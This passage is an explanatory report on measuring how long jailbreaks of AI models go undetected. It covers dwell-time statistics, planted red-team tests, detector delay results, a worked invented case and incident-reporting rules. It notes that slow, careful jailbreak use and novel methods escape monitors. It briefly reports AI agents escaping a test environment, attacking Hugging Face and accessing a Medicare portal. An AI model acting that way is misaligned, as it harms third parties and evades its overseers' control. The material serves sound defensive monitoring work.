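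The starting point can change the result greatly. In the invented case, a team would record six days if it counted from the arrival of the bounty report, but at least 47 if it counted from the earliest known use. If staff read reports on the day they arrived, the six days would shrink to almost nothing, but the jailbreak would still have been in use for at least 41 days.

The choice between a mean and a median matters too. If five intrusions last 1, 2, 4, 10 and 183 days, the mean is 40 days and the median is four. A single long intrusion can dominate the mean, but the median would still be four days if the longest had lasted three years.

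### How investigators date the first intrusion

Investigators usually start with the evidence that revealed the intrusion, such as a malicious program or a stolen account, and work back through login records, file dates and network logs until they find no earlier trace. Like the earliest hit in a developer's logs, the oldest trace shows only that the intrusion had begun by then.

Often the logs don't go back far enough. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, points out that organisations that follow the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days can't see how an intruder got in nearly 400 days earlier. His example is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on equipment such as routers, which store little data and can't run ordinary security software. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (Mandiant, 2026), from the firm where Kutscher works, gives an average dwell time of 393 days for these cases.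 Investigators must have dated many of them from evidence other than ordinary logs, so some may have started even earlier.

Some intruders also clear logs or falsify file dates. Mandiant therefore advises organisations to copy their logs to a central store immediately and to keep administrative logs from network equipment for at least a year. Someone using a jailbreak can't alter the developer's logs, so a hit in them is more trustworthy than a file date on a hacked computer. But many developers keep ordinary logs for only 30 days, and Mandiant considers even 90 days too short.

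### Dwell times in 2025

The targeted attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025 had a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* breaks down the 2025 figure by who noticed the attack first.

| Who noticed first | Share of investigations | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | About 9 days |
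| Somebody outside it | 34% | 25 days |
| The attacker, by announcing the attack | 14% | No figure given |
| All investigations | 100% | 14 days |

It isn't clear whether the 25-day median includes cases where the attacker notified the victim. If it does, the median for other outside warnings is probably longer, because attackers who want a ransom have little reason to wait.

Organisations noticed more of the intrusions themselves in 2025 than in 2024 (52% against 43%), yet the overall median time to detection rose. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities, each with a median of 122 days. The overall median therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on how alert the defenders are. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives medians of 146 days for 2015 and 10 days for 2023, but some of that decline may come from attackers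 announcing themselves sooner rather than from better detection.

### Why the median favours short and noisy intrusions

Mandiant can only investigate intrusions that somebody has noticed. Victims almost always notice ransomware, because it locks their files until they pay, and in 44% of the ransomware cases in 2025 the attackers revealed the intrusion. If a spy copies documents and leaves, Mandiant may never hear of the intrusion.

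Suppose intruders break into 100 organisations. In 40 of them, they demand a ransom after five days. In the other 60, they work so quietly that the organisation would need 300 days to notice, and in 50 of those they leave before then. Investigators see the 40 ransom cases and only ten of the quiet ones, so their median detection time is five days. If the intruders had always stayed until they were noticed, the median across all 100 organisations would have been 300 days.

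Jailbreak records would have a similar bias, so a developer's reported median of 14 days would mainly describe the jailbreaks that were easy to notice.

### Which assumptions hold for jailbreaks

Dwell time needs a clear starting point. Intrusions mostly have one, because the first unauthorised access is a single event on a particular machine. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed the access to another, but the median time between the two groups' access was 22 seconds, so the start date hardly depends on which group the investigators count. A jailbreak can take months to pass from one group of users to another, and its start date also depends on which prompts count as the same jailbreak.

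An intrusion also has a victim with a reason to look for it and a chance of seeing its effects. People who use a jailbreak don't lock the developer's files, disrupt its service or send it a ransom note, although a forum post boasting about the jailbreak can alert the developer. Somebody who loses money to a scam written with a jailbroken model may notice the scam quickly, but has no way of knowing that a model was involved.

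Intruders often stay in a system, and each day there gives defenders another chance to notice them, but a jailbreak can sit unused. If only one person uses it, on 1 March and again on 30 June, the discovery lag could be 121 days even though the developer's monitoring could have caught it on only two days. The lag would reflect how rarely the person used the jailbreak as much as how well the monitoring worked.

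Finally, Mandiant can average over a set of investigations. Developers haven't published a comparable set of jailbreaks, and two developers could count the same activity differently.

The 14-day median is therefore a poor starting estimate for a jailbreak. The 122-day median for espionage is a better comparison for private jailbreaks, because spies also try to look like ordinary users. But the model in the invented case had been public for 121 days at detection, and about half of such intrusions would have gone undetected for longer than that.

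### Two incidents with public dates

Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's AI agents show how long a developer can take to notice what its own systems have done. These agents are models that carry out tasks by using computers and online services. Neither incident was a jailbreak.

| Incident | Start | When OpenAI knew | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Around 20 July | About 9 days |
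| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days |

The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to Herald Business, which cites Reuters, Hugging Face noticed first, so its detection lag must have been shorter than OpenAI's. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only several days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. The two companies first made contact about it around 20 July, about a week after the attack ended.

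The starting point is debatable here as well. Reuters' sources said the models were already trying to escape their test environment on 9 July, which would make OpenAI's lag about 11 days. The Herald Business article dates the escape to 21 July, which can't be right if the attack took place ten days earlier. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, so the article seems to have confused the announcement date with the date of the escape.

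OpenAI presumably had the better records, because it was running the agents. Hugging Face could see an attack but not necessarily who was behind it, while OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but hadn't recognised it as an attack. Evidence of a jailbreak can be split in the same way, with outsiders seeing the effects and only the developer seeing the conversations.

The range for the Medicare portal is wide because only the month of detection is available. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI found the access itself or heard about it from someone else.

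These two lags, and the 84 to 113 days in Anthropic's July disclosure, come from companies that chose or had to publish. They are evidence that a developer can overlook harmful activity in its own records for weeks or months, but we can't tell from them how often that happens.

### Planted tests

In a planted test, an authorised team uses a jailbreak that is new to the monitors, and the developer records how long the monitors take to detect it. Mandiant recommends the same exercise for intrusions, in which a red team imitates current attackers and the organisation measures how quickly its staff detect and respond.

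In a planted test, testers might find a new jailbreak and use it from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. They record the date and time of the first success where the monitoring staff can't see it. The test ends when the staff recognise the jailbreak or after a preset limit, such as 60 days. The developer separately records when an automated system first flagged a conversation and when a person recognised the jailbreak, because a long gap between the two means the developer needs more reviewers rather than a better classifier.

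The main advantage of planted tests is that the developer knows exactly when each one was first used. It also knows which tests its monitors missed, something it can't know for real jailbreaks. A test still undetected at the 60-day limit is recorded as a lag of more than 60 days, which the Kaplan–Meier method can handle.

Planted tests can also supply the delays that back-calculation needs, because planted accounts are among the few whose starting date is certain. After each test, the developer has to remove the planted uses from its other records. Otherwise it might mistake a tester's prompt for the first real use, or count it as a real jailbreak in an audit of undetected ones.

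### What 30 successful tests show

Suppose the developer runs 30 tests and its monitors catch every one within the limit. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the monitors miss a share *p* of such jailbreaks, then

chance of catching all 30 = (1 − *p*)³⁰

With a miss rate of 5%, the chance is about 21%, so a perfect score would be unremarkable. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Here is the same calculation for other numbers of tests:

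| Tests, all caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the monitors miss one test out of 30, the upper limit on their miss rate rises to about 15%. At a 10% miss rate, they would miss about 30 jailbreaks a year if people started using 25 new ones a month.

If the slowest of the 30 detections took 12 days, the developer can be about 95% confident that its monitors would catch at least nine in ten similar jailbreaks within 12 days. It would know much less about how long the slowest tenth take to detect, and those may matter most.

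This assumes the tests are independent. If the 30 prompts are rewordings of three jailbreaks, and the monitors catch either every rewording of a jailbreak or none, the developer has effectively run only three tests. Catching all three is consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%.

### When testers behave unlike real misusers

The calculation also assumes the planted jailbreaks resemble real ones. If testers are easier to catch than real attackers, the monitors will look better than they are, and running more tests won't correct the error.

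Pace is probably the biggest difference. Testers have a job to finish, so they may send dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Suppose the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each use. A tester who uses the jailbreak 40 times in one day has an 87% chance of being caught that day. Someone who uses it twice a week will be caught after 20 uses on average, so the measured lag is ten weeks instead of a day, even though the monitors are equally good in both cases.

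Testers may also choose the standard harmful requests that developers use to train their classifiers, while a real misuser asks about a particular target in ambiguous words. A jailbreak the monitors have not seen before may still rely on a familiar idea. Piet and colleagues' classifier missed most of the successful prompts from attacks unlike those in its training data, so testing only reworded versions of familiar tricks could hide a serious weakness.

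Testers might also use only the developer's own website, although some real misuse goes through resellers or customers whose conversations the developer doesn't store. If the monitoring staff know a test is under way, they may look harder than usual.

Planted tests can also make monitors look worse than they are, because professional testers may hide better than most people who misuse a model. But a developer that wants to know how long a careful private user could go unnoticed should err toward testers who hide too well.

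Testers can make planted tests more realistic by copying the timing of a real jailbreak from old logs, including the days when nobody used it, and by spreading their accounts across products and resellers in rough proportion to traffic. The developer can also bring in outsiders who don't know how the monitors work, and start tests on unannounced dates throughout the year. It should report results for fast and slow testers separately, because a combined average depends on how many of each it happened to use.

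### Detection delay counted in prompts

Researchers can run a similar test in a laboratory by feeding a detector a stream of prompts and switching to a new jailbreak method at a known point. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, from October 2026, does this with 11 attack methods and four small open models. In each experiment, the researchers held back one method and treated the others as known.

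Their detector, Persist-3, looks at the model's internal response to each prompt before the model answers. For each known method, it calculates

*p* = (1 + number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new prompt) / (1 + number of stored examples)

where "unusual" means far from that method's typical prompt. If there are 99 stored examples and the new prompt is more unusual than all of them, *p* is 0.01. A small *p* is evidence that the prompt didn't come from that method. Persist-3 averages −ln(*p*) over the last ten prompts for each known method and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the known method that fits best. It raises an alarm when this number stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. With the paper's threshold of 2.386, even the best-fitting method must have a typical *p* of about 0.09 or less.

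In the main short test, each stream had 40 prompts from a known method followed by 40 from the new one. The researchers compared Persist-3 with two detectors that add up evidence over the whole stream:

| Detector | New methods noticed | Mean delay when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 47% | 8.9 prompts |
| SR-DKW | 69% | 12.2 prompts |
| SR-RAW | 80% | 13.2 prompts |

The detector with the shortest delay noticed the fewest new methods. The researchers warn that delays among detected streams are biased by selection. They found that detectors rarely noticed methods close to a known one, and then mostly through early chance alarms, which make the delay look short for the methods that are hardest to detect. Persist-3 noticed fewer than half of the new methods, so its median delay over all streams is more than 40 prompts, over four times the published mean.

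(The alarms used earlier to illustrate truncation came from switches between two known methods, so they were false alarms and not successful detections.)

The mean delay of 8.94 is a number of prompts, not days. Converting it requires the rate at which prompts using the new method arrive:

delay in days = delay in prompts / prompts per day

The paper gives no such rate, so any figure in days depends on an assumption.

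| Assumed rate | Time for 8.94 prompts | Time for 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | About 2 hours | About 10 hours |
| 10 a day | About 21 hours | 4 days |
| 1 a day | About 9 days | 40 days |
| 2 a week | About 31 days | 20 weeks |

The same detector could therefore take two hours or a month, and for more than half of the new methods it would take longer than the time in the last column. Waiting may not help much, since Persist-3 still detected only 46% in a longer test with 500 prompts after the switch and a stricter threshold.

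Detection would probably be harder in real traffic. The streams contain only attack prompts, whereas a developer would first have to pick those out from millions of harmless conversations, using classifiers that a new jailbreak may already get past. Other people's attacks also interfere with detection. When runs of three prompts from the new method alternated with runs of three from known methods, Persist-3 raised an alarm during only 8% of the new method's runs, compared with 45% when each run had 12 prompts. Sorting prompts by account before running the detector would reduce this mixing, but each account produces fewer prompts a day than the combined stream, so detection would take more days.

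A developer running planted tests can avoid guessing the rate by recording how many prompts each tester sent before detection and how many days passed. It can then estimate the delay for people who use a jailbreak less often than its testers did.

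## Combining the evidence into one estimate: a worked case

A developer with several kinds of evidence must combine them into one estimate that other people can check. In this invented case, the developer released a model on 1 March and detected a jailbreak of it on 30 June. Its logs, outside reports and public posts all contain evidence that the jailbreak was used before that date. The developer counts every variant in the family as the same jailbreak.

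### What each record limits

| Evidence | Date | Limit on the lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | 1 March | At most 121 days | Doesn't show that anyone had the jailbreak then |
| Flagged conversation | 14 May | At least 47 days | A single record, which counts only if the prompt belongs to the family |
| Finder's transcript | 22 May | At least 39 days | The date comes from the finder's own computer |
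| Discord message | 28 May | At least 33 days | Only a reply to the message shows that the variant worked |
| Ordinary logs | 3 June | At least 27 days | The logs begin on 31 May |
| Public post | 5 June | At least 25 days | The author may have used the prompt for weeks before posting it |
| Growth in use | 31 May | None | Growth may have started long after first use |

If the dates are right, all the minimums hold, so the developer uses the largest. The later records therefore don't change the range of 47 to 121 days.

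The growth estimate limits neither end of the range, because its start date of 31 May falls after the flagged conversation. If the extrapolation had given a date in April, that would have been a reason to search April's records again, but it would not have set a new minimum, because nobody would have seen a use of the jailbreak from that month.

The minimum depends on the flagged conversation, so that record needs the most careful check. A person should confirm that the model's answer was harmful, that the prompt meets the family definition, and that the conversation was with the current model, not the previous one.

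### Filling the range with a prior

The records don't show when between 1 March and 14 May the jailbreak was first used, but a prior can suggest which dates are more likely. Earlier sections give two priors, both of which assume exponentially distributed lags. One has a mean of 32.3 days, fitted to ten invented lags, and the other has a mean of 312 days, the average for a set of Windows zero-days. Neither is a good match for a real jailbreak, but they differ enough to show how much the choice of prior matters.

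Under the exponential model with mean *m*, the chance that a lag is longer than *l* days is *S*(*l*) = e^(−*l*/*m*). The developer discards every lag outside the range from *a* to *b* days and keeps the relative chances of the rest. The median is the lag that divides what remains into equal halves:

median = −*m* × ln[(*S*(*a*) + *S*(*b*)) / 2]

Here is the calculation for 47 to 121 days:

| Step | Mean of 32.3 days | Mean of 312 days |
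|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lag longer than 47 days | 23.3% | 86.0% |
| Chance of a lag longer than 121 days | 2.4% | 67.9% |
| Halfway between the two | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| Median lag | 66 days | 82 days |
| Median date of first use | 25 April | 9 April |

Before the developer applies the limits, the two priors have medians of 22 and 216 days. Afterward, the medians are only 16 days apart, so in this case the limits affect the estimate more than the choice of prior does.

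Halving the shorter mean to 16 days gives a median of 58 days, and doubling it to 65 days gives 74, which leaves the same impression. An exponential prior can't give a median above 84 days, the middle of the range, however long its mean, because it always makes a shorter lag more likely than a longer one. The prior with a 312-day mean already gives a median close to that limit.

The medians are still rough, because neither prior narrows the range much. With the shorter prior, 90% of the probability lies between 48 and 109 days, and with the longer one, between 50 and 117. The 9 April date matches the earlier result from optimal linear estimation, but only by coincidence, because neither prior is based on the gaps between known uses.

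The prior would matter much more for an older model. If the developer had released this model two years before detecting the jailbreak, the range would be 47 to 730 days. The shorter prior would give a median of 69 days and the longer one 230 days. A developer in that position should be reluctant to publish a single central estimate.

### Changing one fact at a time

The developer can test the result by changing one fact and repeating the calculation.

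| Change | Range | Median, 32.3-day prior | Median, 312-day prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47–121 days | 66 days | 82 days |
| No flagged conversation | 33–121 days | 53 days | 74 days |
| Broader family | 118–121 days | 119 days | 119 days |
| 90-day logs with uses on the oldest day | 90–121 days | 102 days | 105 days |
| 90-day logs with no use before 14 May | 47 days, or 91–121 days | Near 47 days | Near 47 days |

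Without the flagged conversation, the Discord message of 28 May would set the minimum. A developer that had searched only its own ordinary logs would have a minimum of 27 days instead of 33. The finder's transcript would raise the minimum to 39 days if someone other than the finder could confirm its date.

The broader family includes the role-play prompt that worked on 4 March, which shares no wording with the detected jailbreak. Using this family changes the estimate most, raising the minimum by 71 days and the median by 53 or 37 days, depending on the prior. The range shrinks to three days, but the developer hasn't learned anything about the original jailbreak.

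The effect of longer retention depends on what the extra logs contain. On 30 June, 90 days of logs would reach back to 1 April. If the developer found use of the jailbreak in the 1 April logs, the lag would be at least 90 days, and both priors would give nearly the same median.

If a thorough search of those logs found nothing before 14 May, then either the jailbreak was first used on 14 May, or somebody used it in March and then stopped for at least six weeks. The first is more likely unless the developer has reason to suspect a pause. Of the three changes, only longer retention could give the developer strong evidence that the lag was near the minimum.

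### What "no evidence of earlier use" is worth

In the original case, the developer also searched its flagged conversations from 1 March to 13 May and found no successful use. That result could be very weak evidence that the jailbreak wasn't used before 14 May. If the developer announced that there was "no evidence of earlier use", readers would probably take this to mean that first use was on 14 May.

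To find out, the developer needs to know what share of the jailbreak's uses the classifiers flag. It can estimate this from June, for which it has both kinds of log. Suppose its ordinary logs for June contain about 500 uses, and the classifiers flagged 25 of them, or 5%. If the search recognises 80% of the uses it examines, it had a 4% chance of finding each use in April.

If one person had used the jailbreak twice a week from release day, there would have been about 21 uses before 14 May. The chance of the search missing them all is 0.96²¹, or about 42%, so an empty search would not be surprising. If people had used it five times a day, there would have been about 370 uses, and the search would almost certainly have found one. The search is therefore good evidence against heavy use in spring, but weak evidence against a single careful user.

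The developer can include the empty search in the estimate by giving less weight to start dates that would probably have produced a hit. With two uses a week, each extra week of unseen use multiplies the chance of an empty search by 0.96², or about 0.92. This is equivalent to replacing 1/*m* in the exponential model with 1/*m* + 0.0117. The medians fall from 66 to 62 days and from 82 to 74. Because two uses a week is a guess, the developer should report these figures as a check and keep the original medians as its central estimate.

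The 5% could also be wrong for the spring, because classifiers change and the first version of the jailbreak may have been easier or harder to flag than the June version. When a search finds nothing, the report should therefore give the period searched, the kind of record, the share of uses those records are likely to hold, and the search's recall. For example, an investigator could write, "We found no successful use from 1 March to 13 May. For that period we have only flagged conversations, which probably hold about 5% of uses, and our search finds about 80% of those."

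### A form for reporting the result

A short form can hold everything a reader needs to check the estimate. Here it is for the invented case:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition used | Any variant that the fix blocks, with a similarity threshold set before the search |
| Detection date | 30 June, when staff reproduced a bounty report received on 24 June |
| Earliest confirmed use | 14 May, in a flagged conversation dated by the developer's own servers and read by a person |
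| Share of traffic searchable | From 31 May, all ordinary logs except those of customers whose conversations the developer doesn't store. From 1 March to 30 May, flagged conversations only, with about 5% of this family's uses |
| Measured recall | 80%, from finding 16 of 20 known uses held back from the search |
| Range | 47 to 121 days |
| Central estimate | 66 to 82 days, assuming exponential lags with a mean of 32.3 or 312 days |
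| Other definitions | Template only: at least 27 days, from a use on 3 June |

The range comes from dated records and the central estimate from assumed distributions, so the form should list them separately. A reader who distrusts both priors can still use the range. If a developer has room for only one number, it should give the minimum, preceded by "at least".

The form should give the sample size with the recall figure, because 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 56% to 94%. It should also give the dates of the 20 test prompts, since the search may do worse on older wording.

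### What an outside assessor should ask for

An assessor who sees only the finished form can check the arithmetic but not the dates. To check those, the assessor should ask for:

- the written definition of the family, with the date when the developer settled on it, and the next few prompts that just failed to qualify;
- the ten or so earliest hits, with the model's answers and the reason for accepting or rejecting each one;
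- every report, post or alert about the jailbreak before detection, including those that staff closed as duplicates;
- the date when the developer stopped deleting old logs, and a list of the products, resellers and customers whose traffic it couldn't search;
- the prompts used to test recall, and permission to plant some of the assessor's own;
- the central estimate recalculated with a shorter and a longer prior.

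The rejected prompts are especially useful. In the invented case, the assessor would find the 4 March prompt among them and could judge whether the developer had a good reason to leave it out.

An assessor working for the developer can see only what the contract allows, but regulators may have more power. The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, can require their developers to produce documents showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Its first formal requests, in late August 2026, covered how developers monitor models once they are on the market, among other subjects. The office can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Such a request could make the developer hand over the rejected prompts or the list of missing logs, but it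 couldn't recover conversations that the developer had already deleted.

### Whether incident reports ask when misuse began

Regulators could also collect discovery lags through the reports that developers must file after serious incidents. The rules considered here are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

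The EU code comes closer to requiring the right information. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, requires a report to include the incident's start and end dates, "or best approximations thereof if the precise dates are unclear". The report must also describe the chain of events that led to the incident and, eventually, the inputs used and any way around the safeguards.

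But the start date refers to the incident, not the jailbreak. Suppose somebody used the jailbreak in this example to break into a company's network from 10 to 12 June. The developer could correctly enter those two dates, although the jailbreak had been working since at least 14 May. The earlier use belongs in the chain of events if the developer has found it and considers it relevant. The code's start date is therefore close to what we earlier called the first harmful use.

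The deadlines also leave little time to search. The initial report is due two to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm, with a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must include the start date and the chain of events, but the analysis of how somebody got around the safeguards can come later. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final version within 60 days of resolving it. A developer could therefore start with a rough start date and move it earlier as its search continues.

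The code allows approximate dates but doesn't require the developer to explain how it estimated them. A developer could report 14 May without mentioning that the ordinary logs began on 31 May. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission issued a template in November 2025 with fields matching the code's list. A developer can still add the search window and recall to its description of events.

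The code's preamble acknowledges that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer becomes aware of it. Developers that sign the code agree to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. This preserves the flagged conversation once it is in an incident file, but it doesn't require developers to keep ordinary traffic in case an incident is discovered later.

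California requires less information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four things that the state's reporting system must collect: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The list doesn't include a separate start date. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may amend a report when they learn more, but don't have to.

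Most jailbreaks would never be reported on that form. Harm from misuse is reportable only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The other reportable incidents involve stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A jailbreak that people have used for four months without such harm isn't reportable by itself.

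OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the state's account in Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It was reportable in the EU, however, and OpenAI told the AI Office about it, according to Herbosch and Bastians (2026), *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable in the EU either.

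Even for incidents that qualify, the public may learn little about dates. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish an annual summary, but the information in it will be anonymised and combined. Developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

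The state could collect better dates without changing the law, which sets out what the reporting system must include but doesn't forbid further questions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks. Cal OES already needs the date of discovery to check that a report arrived within 15 days. If it also asked for the date of the earliest known misuse and how far back the developer could search, it could include minimum discovery lags in its annual summary.
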